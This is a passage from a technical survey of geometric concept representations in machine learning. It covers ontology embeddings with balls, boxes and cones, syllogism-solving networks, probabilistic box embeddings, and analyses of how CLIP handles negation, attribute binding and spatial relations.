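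In general, n properties and n objects arranged this way need n − 1 dimensions. This follows from Helly's theorem: if every d + 1 regions in a finite collection of convex regions in d dimensions share a point, then all the regions share a point. The constraint is weak for a network with 512-dimensional activations, because it matters only for groups of at least 514 concepts.

The rule "nobody both admires and despises the same person" is not quasi-chained, because its two conditions, "x admires y" and "x despises y", share both variables. Convex regions can violate it however many dimensions they have. Suppose Ann and Bob each admire themselves and despise each other. If Ann is at 0 and Bob is at 1, "admires" contains (0, 0) and (1, 1), while "despises" contains (0, 1) and (1, 0). Both regions are convex, so they also contain (0.5, 0.5), and a person halfway between Ann and Bob would both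 admire and despise themselves. The four pairs are arranged like the tigers, zebras, lions and cows in the first section.

The similar rule "if x admires y and x despises y, then x has mixed feelings about y" also falls outside the theorem. On its own, we can satisfy it by making the region for "has mixed feelings about" large enough to contain the overlap of the "admires" and "despises" regions. That region then contains (0.5, 0.5), which implies nothing about Ann or Bob. The rule becomes impossible to satisfy only when combined with other rules that limit the region, such as "nobody has mixed feelings about anyone".

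One remedy is to transform the pairs before requiring convexity. The function (x − y)² maps Ann's and Bob's feelings about themselves to 0 and their feelings about each other to 1, so two separate intervals can represent the relations. A linear transformation would not help, because it preserves midpoints. A neural network could learn a suitable non-linear transformation. Standard linear programming can check that the rules hold for ordinary convex regions, but *From Knowledge Graph Embedding to Ontology Embedding?* leaves open how to check them after a learned non-linear transformation.

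### Balls, boxes and cones as models of ontologies

Many practical systems embed ontologies written in the description logic EL++. EL++ can express "and" and conditions such as "has a parent who is a doctor", but it has no general "or" or "not". *Ontology Embedding* (Chen, Mashkova and colleagues, 2024) attributes the popularity of EL++ to its fast reasoning and to its having enough expressive power for real ontologies, such as the medical terminology SNOMED CT.

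Bourgaux and colleagues compared nine ways of embedding ontologies or collections of facts. A method is sound if only consistent ontologies have a geometric model, and complete if every consistent ontology has one. The last column of the table shows whether a method can represent any list of facts as true and all others as false when there are no rules.

| Method | Main shape | Sound | Complete | Fits any list of facts |
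|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convex models | Convex regions | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Axis-aligned cone models | Cones | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| ELEm | Balls | No | No | No |
| EmEL++ | Balls | No | No | No |
| ELBE | Boxes | No | No | No |
| BoxEL | Boxes | Yes | No | No |
| Box²EL | Boxes | No | No | Yes |
| BoxE | Boxes | Yes | No | Yes |
| ExpressivE | Parallelograms | Yes | No | Yes |

The two complete methods were the only ones without an implementation. The methods cover different languages, so the table is not a ranking. The cones, for example, are complete for ALC with limited nesting of quantifiers. An incomplete method also fails every test of faithfulness, because some consistent ontologies have no model in it.

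ELEm can satisfy contradictory statements because it represents individuals, like concepts, as balls. An open ball of radius zero is empty, and the empty set lies inside every ball, so an ontology containing both "there are no unicorns" and "Bella is a unicorn" has a model in which the balls for Bella and for unicorns are both empty. BoxEL avoids this by representing each individual as a point.

ELEm also represents relations as fixed steps. If Ann owns a dog called Rex and a cat called Tom, the step for "owns" must move Ann's ball inside both Rex's ball and Tom's. If no dog is a cat, those two balls cannot overlap, so Ann's ball must be empty. Ann then counts as both a dog and a cat. EmEL++ adds rules between relations, but it can express "mother of implies parent of" only by giving both relations the same step, which makes every parent a mother.

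Box²EL represents a relation with one box for its first argument and one for its second. To express "a parent's brother is an uncle", it places the first box for "has parent" inside the first box for "has uncle". If the ontology also contains the rule that anyone whose uncle is a doctor is a doctor's nephew or niece, Box²EL then wrongly implies that anyone whose parent is a doctor is also a doctor's nephew or niece.

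Boxes represent "and" better than balls do, because two overlapping boxes intersect in a box, whereas two overlapping balls usually intersect in a lens. But if every pair in a group of boxes overlaps, all the boxes share a point. This is because each box is an interval in each coordinate, and intervals that overlap in pairs share a value. Combining the shared values from all the coordinates gives a point that lies in every box. Boxes therefore cannot represent the three flats in any number of dimensions, although three discs in the plane can. This alone makes BoxEL incomplete.

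A strongly faithful method accepts only the facts an ontology entails, so it cannot predict missing ones. Bourgaux and colleagues therefore recommend strong faithfulness for general statements ("every dog is an animal") and weak faithfulness for facts about individuals. They found that the main obstacles to faithfulness were the empty concept and relations that exclude each other.

Lacerda, Ozaki and Guimarães (2023), in *Strong Faithfulness for ELH Ontology Embeddings*, proved that convex models can be strongly faithful for both general statements and facts in ELH, a small relative of EL++. Their proof uses vectors whose coordinates are all 0 or 1, which are the corners of a cube. The convex hull of some corners never contains another corner, so making the regions convex puts no known individual into a new concept. They also showed that one dimension is not enough. The theorem guarantees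 that a faithful model exists, but not that training would find it. They describe the result as the foundation of a later system called FaithEL.

### A network that solves syllogisms with balls

A syllogism draws a conclusion from two premises. For example, all Greeks are human and all humans are mortal, so all Greeks are mortal. Each statement has one of four forms, "all X are Y", "some X are Y", "no X are Y" or "some X are not Y". There are 256 kinds of syllogism, of which 24 are valid.

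Dong, Jamnik and Liò (2025), in *Neural Reasoning for Sure Through Constructing Explainable Models*, built a network that determines which syllogisms are valid by arranging three balls. "All X are Y" places the ball for X inside the ball for Y, and "no X are Y" keeps them apart. "Some X are not Y" is the negation of the first, and "some X are Y" is the negation of the second. Every ball has a positive radius, so no concept is empty, and "some X are Y" follows from "all X are Y".

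To test whether "some lawyers are presidents" and "no presidents are scientists" imply "some lawyers are not scientists", the network looks for a counterexample, an arrangement of balls in which the premises hold but all lawyers are scientists. It starts with three identical balls, one for each group, and gradually changes their positions and sizes. The search fails because the "lawyers" ball cannot lie inside "scientists" and also overlap "presidents" when "scientists" and "presidents" are apart.

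Dong and colleagues proved that their procedure finds an arrangement in a single pass whenever one exists, so a failed pass means that the syllogism is valid. The network needed no training data and classified all 256 kinds of syllogism correctly in each of nine tests, with between 2 and 3,000 dimensions. It works in hyperbolic space, which is curved, but the researchers proved the same single-pass guarantee for a version with ordinary balls.

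The network receives statements already translated into relations between balls, so its results show that balls can represent syllogisms, but not that an ordinary network would learn to use balls this way. A list of the 24 valid kinds of syllogism would also give the right answers.

Dong, Liò and colleagues added "not" in a later version, *An AI Monkey Gets Grapes for Sure* (2026), by replacing the balls with circular caps on the surface of a sphere. Everything outside a cap is another cap, so caps can represent "not" exactly. As with half-spaces, however, the intersection of two caps is generally not a cap.

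This network handled 16 further types of argument, including "the grape is in jar A or jar B; it is not in jar A; so it is in jar B". It was correct on all 64 test statements in every number of dimensions tried. But it translates "every F is a G or an H" as "every F is a G, or every F is an H". This translation is correct for a single grape but wrong for a group, because a shop where every pet is a cat or a dog may have both.

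Dong and colleagues also gave the 256 syllogisms to GPT-5, a language model from 2025, in four different wordings. It correctly judged whether the three statements were consistent in 98–100% of cases, but its answer and diagram were both correct in only 90–93%.

Dong, Jamnik and Liò (2026), in *Data-driven Machine Learning Cannot Reach Symbolic-level Logical Reasoning*, argue that more training data cannot close this gap. From "all A are B" and "all B are C", both "all A are C" and "some A are C" follow, but softmax cannot give both continuations a probability of 100%. They also argue that training stops once accuracy reaches 100%, even if the explanations are still wrong.

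Neither point establishes a limit on what networks can learn. A model can judge each conclusion in a separate question, and training can continue after it stops making errors, as in the experiments where margins kept growing. The three researchers also tested Euler Net, an image network that solves syllogisms from pictures of circles. It was 99.8% accurate on standard test pictures but only 56% accurate on randomly drawn circles, and repeatedly adding to its training data raised its accuracy on random circles to 97%. This shows that one small network depended heavily on its training pictures.

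### Spatial relations between concepts

The region connection calculus is a formal language for spatial reasoning. Its best-known version, RCC-8, distinguishes eight relations between two regions A and B:

- A and B are apart.
- They touch only at their boundaries.
- They partly overlap.
- They are equal.
- A is inside B and touches B's boundary.
- A is inside B and does not touch B's boundary.
- B is inside A and touches A's boundary.
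- B is inside A and does not touch A's boundary.

When concepts are regions, a concept inside another is subsumed by it, and concepts that are apart exclude each other. RCC-8 also distinguishes between a concept well inside another and one that reaches the other's edge from within, which ordinary set notation does not.

Some inferences hold for regions of any shape. If the region for "dog" is inside the region for "animal", and "animal" does not overlap "vehicle", then "dog" does not overlap "vehicle" either. Requiring regions to be convex allows further inferences because it rules out some combinations of relations. Which combinations it rules out depends on the number of dimensions.

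On a line, three intervals cannot all touch one another without overlapping, although three discs in the plane can. An interval also cannot partly overlap three separate intervals, because each of the three would have to contain one of the first interval's two ends. In the plane, a long strip can partly overlap three separate discs. If regions may consist of several pieces, both arrangements are possible even on a line.

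With enough dimensions, convexity no longer restricts which concepts can contain, partly overlap or exclude one another. If each object in a finite list of examples has its own axis, as before, and each concept is the convex hull of its examples, then two hulls share a point only if the concepts share an example, and one hull lies inside another only if all its examples belong to the other concept. Thickening the hulls slightly gives them volume without changing these relations. The way concepts overlap in a network with thousands of dimensions is therefore weak evidence about whether their regions are convex.

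### Reasoning about what lies between

Convexity also supports inferences from betweenness. One concept lies between two others if its region is inside the convex hull of theirs. A convex set that contains two regions also contains their convex hull. So if orange lies between red and yellow, and the convex region for "warm colour" contains both, then it also contains orange.

The inference is only as reliable as the assumption that the larger concept is convex. For example, some swans are white and others are black, so the inference would wrongly predict grey swans.

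Some shapes support more inferences than convexity alone. The complement of a half-space is also convex, so if "cold colour" is a half-space that overlaps neither red nor yellow, it does not overlap orange, which lies between them. An axis-aligned box contains the smallest box around any two of its points. If the box for "suitable flat" contains a small cheap flat and a large expensive one, it must therefore also contain a small expensive flat.

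Exact betweenness is rare in a network's activation space, because in many dimensions a point almost never falls inside the convex hull of a few others. A practical test would have to check whether the activations for "orange" lie near the hull of those for "red" and "yellow".

### When cones exclude each other

Any two closed cones share the origin, so mutually exclusive concepts cannot be represented by cones with no points in common. In the cone models that Bourgaux and colleagues compared, two concepts exclude each other if their cones meet only at the origin.

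The relations of RCC-8 then apply to directions instead of points. In the plane, the first and third quadrants are apart because they share no direction. The first and second quadrants touch because they share only the upward direction. The wedge from 30 to 60 degrees lies inside the first quadrant without touching its boundary. The wedge from 0 to 45 degrees also lies inside the quadrant but touches its boundary.

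Under polar negation, "no A is a B" can mean either that the two cones share only the origin or that A lies inside the polar cone of B. The first condition is weaker. The rays at 45 and 90 degrees satisfy it, but neither ray lies in the polar cone of the other. The two meanings agree for every pair of concepts exactly when the cones meet Özçep and colleagues' condition for the distributive law. Axis-aligned cones meet this condition, but arbitrary cones may not.

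### Probabilities from shifted orthants

The size of a concept's region can also represent how likely the concept is. An order embedding represents each concept by a point x with non-negative coordinates. The concept's region contains every point whose coordinates are each at least as large as the corresponding coordinate of x, so it is an orthant (a quadrant, in two dimensions) with its corner at x. General concepts have corners near the origin, and more specific concepts have corners farther out.

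These regions have infinite volume, so probabilities require a measure that gives less weight to distant points. A probabilistic version uses

p(x) = e^(−(x₁ + x₂ + …)).

Two orthants with corners x and y overlap in the orthant whose corner takes the larger value in each coordinate. For example, the orthants with corners (1, 0) and (0.5, 1) have probabilities e^(−1) = 0.37 and e^(−1.5) = 0.22. Their overlap has its corner at (1, 1), so their joint probability is e^(−2) = 0.14. This is higher than the 0.37 × 0.22 = 0.08 expected if the concepts were independent, so knowing that one concept applies makes the other more likely.

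Vilnis, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Probabilistic Embedding of Knowledge Graphs with Box Lattice Measures*, proved that orthants can never represent a negative correlation if the coordinates are independent. Let uᵢ be the probability that coordinate i reaches the first concept's corner, and let vᵢ be the same for the second concept. The probability of each concept is the product of its uᵢ or vᵢ. For both concepts to apply, coordinate i must reach the larger of the two corner values, which has probability min(uᵢ, vᵢ). Since neither number exceeds 1, min(uᵢ, vᵢ) ≥ uᵢvᵢ. Multiplying over all coordinates gives

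P(A and B) ≥ P(A) × P(B).

When concepts are represented as orthants, learning that something is a plant can never make it less likely to be a dog, because all orthants extend to infinity in the same directions and so any two overlap.

The proof depends on independent coordinates, and the result can fail for correlated Gaussian distributions. Suppose two Gaussian coordinates have mean zero and a correlation of −0.5. Let concept A require only that the first be positive, and B only that the second be positive. Each concept has a probability of 1/2, but their joint probability is 1/6, which is less than 1/4, the product of their probabilities. Vilnis and colleagues suggest that the proof also covers correlated Gaussians because whitening makes their coordinates independent, but whitening also tilts the orthants, so the proof no longer applies.

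In a trained network, the natural measure of a region is the share of actual activations inside it. Activation coordinates are usually correlated, so the theorem does not rule out representing negatively correlated concepts, even with half-spaces or orthants.

### Probabilities from boxes

Vilnis and colleagues solved the problem by replacing orthants with boxes inside a cube of side 1, where a concept's probability is the volume of its box. In one dimension, a box is an interval. The intervals from 0 to 0.5 and from t to t + 0.5 each have probability 0.5, and for t between 0 and 0.5 their joint probability is 0.5 − t. Their correlation is therefore 1 − 4t, which takes every value from 1 to −1 as t increases from 0 to 0.5.

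Subtraction can give the probabilities of negated concepts, even though the complement of a box is not a box. For example, P(deer and not white) = P(deer) − P(deer and white). Vilnis and colleagues trained a toy model with 19 concepts in two dimensions, using only the probabilities of single concepts and pairs. In this model, the probability of "deer" was 0.12, rising to 0.50 given "animal" and to 0.54 given "animal" and "not white".

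Boxes cannot represent every combination of probabilities. If the boxes for "cheap", "central" and "quiet" each overlap the other two, all three share some volume, so the probability that a flat has all three properties cannot be zero.

Separate boxes are also hard to train. If two boxes do not overlap, a small movement leaves their joint probability at zero, so the gradient is zero and gradient descent does not move them. Vilnis and colleagues replaced the joint probability with a lower bound, the sum of the two volumes minus the volume of the smallest box containing both. Increasing this bound draws separate boxes together.

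On a test of "is a kind of" relations in WordNet, 50-dimensional boxes reached 92.2% accuracy, and 100-dimensional probabilistic order embeddings, which use the same number of parameters, reached 91.7%. Filling in only the relations that follow from known ones gave 88.2%, so the improvement from boxes was small.

Boxes had a clearer advantage on 45 million pairs of image captions, where the task was to predict how likely one caption is given another. For captions containing words absent from training, the boxes' predictions had a correlation of 0.90 with the actual probabilities, compared with 0.85 for order embeddings. The advantage was greatest for small probabilities.

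Cones can also represent probabilities if we measure their share of all directions. In the plane, a cone corresponds to an arc of a circle, and Dong and colleagues suggest treating such arcs as events. If A covers 0 to 90 degrees and B covers 60 to 120 degrees, half of B lies inside A, so P(A given B) is 1/2.

### The geometries compared

In the table below, "exact" means that the operation gives the same result as the ordinary set operation, and that this result is either empty or a shape of the same kind. "None" means that the geometry has no general version of the operation. The "Between" column shows whether a concept that contains two points must also contain everything between them.

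| Geometry | A and B | A or B | Not A | Every A is a B | No A is a B | Between |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half-spaces | None | None | Exact | Only with the same direction | Only with opposite directions | Yes, and for "not A" |
| Balls | None | None | None | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Axis-aligned boxes | Exact | Smallest box around both | None | Yes | Yes | Yes, in each coordinate separately |
| Convex regions | Exact | Convex hull | None | Yes | Yes | Yes |
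| Closed convex cones | Exact | Conic hull | Polar cone | Yes | Cones share only the origin | Yes |
| Axis-aligned cones | Exact | Conic hull, with classical laws | Polar cone, with classical laws | Yes | Cones are at least 90 degrees apart | Yes |
| Shifted orthants | Exact | Smallest orthant around both | None | Yes | Never | Yes, in each coordinate separately |
| Caps on a sphere | None | None | Exact | Yes | Yes | Along the shorter arc, if the cap is smaller than a hemisphere |

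## Negation, subsumption and spatial relations in image-text models

In most of the systems just compared, designers chose the shapes with reasoning in mind. CLIP is an example of what a trained network can do with a much simpler geometry. It turns each picture and each caption into a vector, and measures how well they match by the angle between the two vectors. Researchers have documented its mistakes with "not", "left of" and "the red one" in detail, but disagree about whether the geometry causes them.

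### CLIP's training objective

CLIP has one encoder for images and another for text. Both scale their output to length 1, so all pictures and captions are points on a sphere, and the inner product of two vectors is the cosine of the angle between them. Training uses large batches of pictures with their captions, originally 32,768 pairs at a time. If s_jk is the cosine between picture j and caption k, the loss for picture j is

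−log( e^(s_jj/τ) / Σ_k e^(s_jk/τ) ),

where τ is a small learned number. This loss is low when the picture is closer to its own caption than to the other captions in the batch. A matching loss compares each caption with all the pictures.

Only differences between cosines affect the loss. With τ = 0.01, a caption whose cosine is 0.05 higher than another's is assigned about 150 times the probability (e^5), even if both cosines are low.

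The training objective rarely requires an encoder to distinguish small words such as "not". People seldom mention what a picture lacks, and a batch that contains "a dog on the grass" almost never also contains "a dog not on the grass". An encoder can therefore reach a low loss by treating a caption as a bag of words and mostly ignoring "not". Sammani, Chamiti and colleagues (2026), in *When Negation Is a Geometry Problem in Vision-Language Models*, give this as one of two explanations for CLIP's trouble with negation. The other is that a single vector for each picture or caption is too limited.

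### Negated captions

*Vision-Language Models Do Not Understand Negation* (Alhamoud, Alshammari and colleagues, 2025) introduces NegBench, which has 79,000 test examples based on photographs, videos and medical scans. In one task, a model must find the picture that fits a caption such as "a beach with no people". In the other, it must choose the correct caption for a picture from four options. The wrong options affirm something absent or deny something present.

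On COCO, a collection of everyday photographs, adding negation to the captions reduced the share of correct pictures among the top five results by 7–8 percentage points for three standard CLIP models. In the multiple-choice task, most models scored close to the 25% expected from guessing, and the best score was 39%. Encoders with up to 632 million parameters did no better than smaller ones. *NegVQA* (2025) tested 20 vision-language models on negated questions and also found serious limitations. As model size increased, performance first fell and then rose.

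On another set of photographs, VOC2007, CLIP chose the right caption 82% of the time when that caption was affirmative and 3% of the time when it was negative. A model that ignores "not" would also do worse than guessing when the correct caption is negative. Suppose a picture shows a dog and no cat. The correct caption is "This image does not include a cat", and one wrong caption is "This image does not include a dog". If the model ignores "not", the wrong caption fits the picture better.

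Fine-tuning CLIP on millions of synthetic negated captions raised its multiple-choice score on COCO from 39.2% to 47.3%, and adding multiple-choice training raised it to 54.4%. The share of negated captions for which the matching picture ranked in the top five rose from 48.0% to 57.8%. But fine-tuning on the same images with ordinary captions raised that share to 54.5%, so most of the improvement in retrieval did not depend on negated captions.

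Retrieval scores are also a poor measure of negation. NegBench counts only one picture as correct for each caption, although many photographs may fit "a kitchen with no person in sight". Sammani and colleagues instead used Qwen3-VL, a model that answers questions about pictures, to judge the results. CLIP's top picture fitted the non-negated part of the caption in 47.2% of cases, and in 40.3% it also lacked the excluded object. Most of CLIP's failures in this test were therefore failures to match the non-negated part.

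### The argument that cosine similarity cannot work

Kang, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Is CLIP ideal?*, argue that better training cannot solve these problems. They set four conditions for an ideal space of unit vectors compared by cosine:

- **Content:** a picture is closer to the names of the objects it shows than to other names, and pictures of the same object are closer to each other than to pictures of other objects.
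- **Attribute binding:** a red cube with a blue sphere has a different vector from a blue cube with a red sphere.
- **Spatial relations:** moving the objects changes the vector, and pictures that share a location or relation are closer than pictures that don't.
- **Negation:** a caption is farther from its own negation than from any other caption, and so is a picture that fits the caption. "Not chair" and "not penguin" are closer than "chair" and "penguin", because many pictures fit both negations.

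Kang and colleagues claim that no such space can satisfy the content condition together with any of the others. Their proof starts with a picture of two objects, for which they choose the vector as close as possible to both objects' vectors and as far as possible from all others. If the vectors of all the objects add up to roughly zero, the best choice is the sum of the two objects' vectors, rescaled to length 1.

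If the object vectors are perpendicular, the vector for a picture of k objects would then have a cosine of 1/√k with each of them, or 0.71 for two objects and 0.35 for eight. In CLIP, the average cosine between a COCO picture and the names of its objects similarly fell as the number of objects grew. Beyond six to eight objects, the cosine was about the same for pictures of random noise.

The binding proof also assumes that "red" adds the same vector to every object. The vector for a red cube with a blue sphere is then cube + sphere + red + blue, the same as for a blue cube with a red sphere.

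These proofs require each vector to be in the best possible position, but the conditions are inequalities that other positions can also satisfy. Let s be the vector that the two pictures share, and let e be a new direction perpendicular to every vector used so far. Move one picture to s + 0.1e and the other to s − 0.1e, then rescale both to length 1. Each picture's cosines with the object names stay in the same order, because rescaling multiplies them all by the same number. The two pictures now have a cosine of 0.98 instead of 1, so the binding condition holds. If their captions shift in the same way, each picture is also closer to its own caption than to the other's.

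Trained CLIP models give different vectors to pictures that differ only in which object has which attribute. Koishigarina, Uselis and Oh (2025), in *CLIP Behaves like a Bag-of-Words Model Cross-modally but not Uni-modally*, trained linear probes to recover the attribute of a particular object in scenes with two objects. The probes were 95–99% accurate on image vectors and 99–100% on text vectors, where guessing would give 12% or 25%. Probes on encoders trained to recognise attributes without pairing them with objects were less accurate, at 66% for images and 85% for text. Yet CLIP chose the correct caption over one with the attributes swapped only 50–56% of the time.

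The image and text vectors therefore both encode the pairing, but in ways that don't match. Applying a single learned linear map to the text vectors improved the matching. Kang and colleagues had predicted that no such map could supply the missing properties.

The proof for spatial relations has the same weakness. Suppose three pictures each show a cup and a plate:

- In picture 1, both are in the left half, with the cup left of the plate.
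- In picture 2, both are in the left half, with the cup right of the plate.
- In picture 3, both are in the right half, with the cup left of the plate.

Picture 1 should be fairly close to picture 2, which shares its locations, and to picture 3, which shares its relation. If every vector is in its best position, the spatial parts of pictures 2 and 3 point in opposite directions, so picture 1 cannot be close to both. Giving pictures 1, 2 and 3 the spatial parts (1, 0), (0.5, 0.87) and (0.5, −0.87) avoids this conflict, because the first has an inner product of 0.5 with each of the others.

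For negation, Kang and colleagues spread the object vectors out evenly, as in neural collapse, and put "not chair" directly opposite "chair". Reversing both vectors in a pair doesn't change the angle between them, so "not chair" and "not penguin" are exactly as far apart as "chair" and "penguin", which violates the negation condition.

Adding the same component to every negation solves this. Let chair = (1, 0, 0), penguin = (−0.5, 0.87, 0) and car = (−0.5, −0.87, 0), and define "not x" as −0.6x + (0, 0, 0.8). "Not chair" has a cosine of −0.6 with "chair", 0.3 with "penguin" and 0.46 with "not penguin". The cosine between "chair" and "penguin" is −0.5. If each object's picture has the same vector as its name, all the inequalities for negation hold. With a threshold of zero, "not chair" accepts the pictures at least 90 degrees from "chair", which is polar negation.

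Kang and colleagues' argument therefore explains how a space can fail if training pushes every vector to its individual optimum, but it doesn't prove that cosine similarity makes the four conditions incompatible.

### A direction for "not"

CLIP's text encoder has something like this shared component. Sammani and colleagues used a language model to negate 4,000 COCO captions, then trained linear probes to distinguish the originals from the negated versions. Probes at the encoder's fourth layer were at least 99% accurate in three CLIP models. This test is fairly easy, since a probe only needs to detect a word such as "no" or "without", not what the word applies to.

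They then steered the encoder by replacing the activation h at every layer with (1 − α)h + α|h|w, where w is the probe's unit-length direction and α is 0.13. The test used 900 short queries, such as "a supermarket scene with a shopping cart but no cashier", and 25,000 photographs. As scored by the largest judge model, steering raised the share of correct top results from 44.9% to 54.3%. A CLIP model fine-tuned on 12 million examples reached 53.1%, although the fine-tuned model scored slightly higher than steering with two smaller judge models.

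This intervention shows that the direction affects CLIP's output. But unlike a complement or a polar cone, which depends on the concept being negated, the added direction is the same whether the query excludes a cashier or a car, so it cannot specify what to exclude. Adding it may work by making later layers give more weight to a negation already in the caption.

### Subtracting one region from another

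In *SpaceVLM*, Kazemi Ranjbar, Alhamoud and Ghassemi (2025) give another reason to doubt that a single vector can represent "not a cat". If a caption's vector has a cosine of at least c with each of m mutually perpendicular picture vectors, then c is at most 1/√m, or 0.1 for 100 pictures. They conclude that no vector can separate pictures without cats from pictures with cats.

This conclusion doesn't follow, because the cut-off can be negative. Suppose every cat picture has a cosine of at least 0.8 with some direction, and every other picture has at most 0.3. With the opposite direction, cat pictures have cosines of at most −0.8 and the others at least −0.3, so a cut-off of −0.5 separates them.

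The bound shows that "not a cat" cannot be close to all the varied pictures it fits. This matters when a model ranks captions for the same picture, because "a dog" may score higher than "not a cat" even though both are true. The bound is looser for real CLIP vectors, which are concentrated in some directions. If every pair of pictures had a cosine of 0.5, the bound would approach 0.71 as the number of pictures grew.

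SpaceVLM treats each concept as a cap on the sphere, the set of vectors whose cosine with a central vector is at least a threshold t. To support this, Kazemi Ranjbar and colleagues used CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes. They measured cosines between pictures of the same class, and between pictures and captions naming their class. They report compact, well-separated clusters, but cosines within classes show only that the clusters are compact. Showing that they are well separated also requires cosines between classes.

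For a caption of the form "A but not B", a language model first writes two affirmative captions, one for A and one for B. CLIP turns these into vectors a and b. The target region is the cap around a minus the cap around b, and the search uses the region's central direction,

d = (sin(α + θ/2) a − sin(α − θ/2) b) / sin θ,

where α = arccos t is the radius of each cap and θ is the angle between a and b. (One printed version of the formula has a plus sign, but the pseudocode has the minus sign, which fits the geometry.)

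Suppose t = 0.9, so α is about 26 degrees, and θ is 30 degrees. The cap around b ends at 26 degrees and the cap around a ends at 56, measured from b along the arc through a. The part of a's cap outside b's cap is centred at 41 degrees, so d lies 11 degrees beyond a. The formula assumes that the caps overlap. If θ were 60 degrees, they would not overlap, and the formula would move d about 4 degrees from a towards b.

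The target region is everything in A's cap that is outside B's, so it uses the ordinary complement. Polar negation would exclude far more, accepting only vectors at least 116 degrees from b. But the search ranks pictures by their cosine with d alone, so the pictures above any cut-off form a new cap around d, not A's cap with a piece removed. In practice, SpaceVLM subtracts a multiple of one vector from another and uses the caps to decide how much to subtract.

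The best values of t were between 0.90 and 0.95, which gives caps with a radius of 18–26 degrees. A cap this narrow around a caption could contain no pictures, because earlier work that Kang and colleagues cite found a gap between CLIP's image vectors and its text vectors.

The method still works well. The table shows CLIP's accuracy on the multiple-choice task, in percent, without and with SpaceVLM. MSR-VTT is a video collection. "Mixed" captions affirm one thing and deny another.

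| Type of correct caption | COCO | VOC2007 | MSR-VTT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Affirmative | 70.0 / 77.4 | 80.9 / 85.8 | 60.9 / 81.2 |
| Negative | 6.6 / 71.8 | 3.0 / 84.2 | 15.6 / 34.0 |
| Mixed | 38.4 / 50.0 | 58.0 / 76.8 | 18.3 / 60.3 |
| All | 39.2 / 66.3 | 37.9 / 81.1 | 31.6 / 58.0 |

In retrieval on COCO, the share of negated captions whose picture was in the top five rose from 47.9% to 55.1%, about the same as for captions without negation. CLIP itself did not change, but the language model that splits the captions and identifies what "not" applies to had trained on small parts of the COCO and VOC2007 tests. The results show that CLIP's vectors for ordinary concepts are good enough to exclude an object once another model has identified it as negated.

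### Extracting a hierarchy

Subsumption is harder to find with cosine similarity, because the measure is the same in both directions. In *Unveiling Ontological Commitment in Multi-Modal Foundation Models*, Keser, Schwalbe and colleagues (2024) extracted a hierarchy from CLIP by clustering. They started with the text vectors for the ten classes of CIFAR-10, such as "cat", "truck" and "frog", and repeatedly merged the closest groups. Each parent's vector is the average of its children's vectors. To name a parent, they took terms related to its children from ConceptNet, a database of everyday knowledge, and chose the term whose vector was nearest to the parent's.

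Keser and colleagues judged how well a tree matched human ideas by using it to classify pictures. Each picture starts at the top and moves to the closest child at every branch until it reaches a class. With the largest CLIP model, the tree gave the correct class for 92% of pictures, compared with 95% when the model matched pictures directly to the ten class names. With a weaker model given bare class names, accuracy fell from 70% with direct matching to 46% with the tree, which first checked for "vehicle" and then for "meat".

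These figures measure how well a tree preserves CLIP's own classifications. They don't directly measure agreement with a human taxonomy, because a tree that grouped animals by their usual backgrounds might also lead most pictures to the right class. Clustering produces a tree from any set of vectors, including random ones. A direct test would count how many of the tree's groupings occur in WordNet or another taxonomy.

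Keser and colleagues came closer to such a test by adding ancestors from an existing hierarchy to each class name, as in "animal, pet, cat". The largest model's accuracy fell from 95% to 52% with ancestor names from WordNet, and to 54% with names from GPT-4. CLIP mostly misclassified classes with technical ancestors, such as "non-mammalian vertebrate". The drop may reflect unfamiliar wording as much as a different hierarchy, especially if CLIP treats the added words as a bag of words.

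General relations cause a similar difficulty. "Beside" covers both "left of" and "right of", so Kang and colleagues place it at their average. If the two relations have exactly opposite spatial parts, those parts cancel in the average, which then represents only the objects. A picture of a cup above a plate is then closer to "cup beside plate" than to "cup left of plate", although neither caption fits. The cancellation would be incomplete if "left of" and "right of" shared a component for horizontal arrangement.

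### Relations between objects in a picture

"Inside" can describe a relation between two objects in a picture or two concepts in activation space, and RCC-8 can express both. The pictures that fit the caption "the dog is inside the car" are a subset of those that show both a dog and a car, but the caption doesn't imply that the region for "dog" is inside the region for "car". A network could therefore represent subsumption well and still confuse "left of" with "right of".

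Relations between objects also have shapes in activation space. Suppose two coordinates hold the horizontal positions of a cup, c, and a plate, p. "The cup is left of the plate" is the half-plane c < p, which a linear probe can detect. "Horizontally close" is a strip where |c − p| is at most some limit. The strip is convex but is not a half-plane. "Far apart" is the two separate regions outside the strip. If other coordinates hold the edges of a cup and a box, "the cup is inside the box" is an intersection of four half-spaces, one for each side of the box.

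All of these require the network to keep track of which position belongs to which object, as it must with colours. A plain sum of "cup", "plate", "left" and "right" would not distinguish a cup left of a plate from a plate left of a cup. The theorem of Uselis and colleagues doesn't show how networks do this, because its concepts include neither attribute binding nor relations between objects.

Kang and colleagues compared every word token with every image patch to recover information that a single vector might lose. A small network then scored the resulting grid of cosines. For words such as "left of", which have no visible counterpart, they replaced CLIP's cosines with fixed random patterns, one per relation. The table shows accuracy in percent.

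| Test | Guessing | CLIP | Grid of cosines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Binding, CLEVR | 25.0 | 20.2 | 39.9 |
| Binding, Natural Colors | 50.0 | 63.1 | 95.7 |
| Binding, Visual Genome | 50.0 | 61.8 | 68.1 |
| Spatial, WhatsUp | 25.0 | 30.5 | 63.7 |
| Spatial, COCO | 50.0 | 48.9 | 72.4 |
| Spatial, Visual Genome | 50.0 | 51.5 | 67.0 |
| Negation, COCO | 25.0 | 41.5 | 48.6 |
| Negation, VOC2007 | 25.0 | 37.9 | 49.0 |

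CLIP's spatial scores are close to chance, and the grid improves them most. A version trained on synthetic pictures scored 62.6% on WhatsUp, and 48.6% without the fixed patterns. A small network trained on the same pictures but given only CLIP's single image and text vectors scored 25.4%.

The grid keeps the patches in order, so the second network can work out positions from where the matches occur. Its success therefore doesn't show that CLIP has an internal code for "left of". The single vectors may still contain spatial information, even though the small network failed with them, because it may not have learned to extract it. Probes like those that recovered colours could test whether they do.

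Even a successful probe would not show whether a model uses the information. For MolmoBot, the robot-control model from the first section, the causal evidence is about the gripper, not about how the model encodes distance.

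## Tests that tell the geometries apart

An accurate probe for "striped" or "left of" is compatible with several geometries. If a hyperplane separates striped pictures from the rest, the striped activations may fill a half-space, a ball, a wedge or two separate clusters. To tell these shapes apart, a researcher has to examine points where their predictions differ, and many of those points don't come from any real input.

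### Five tests

- Interpolate between two instances of the concept. If the concept is convex, every point on the segment is also an instance. If it is a half-space, every point between two non-instances is also a non-instance.
- Multiply an instance by a range of positive numbers. If the concept is a cone, all the multiples are instances.
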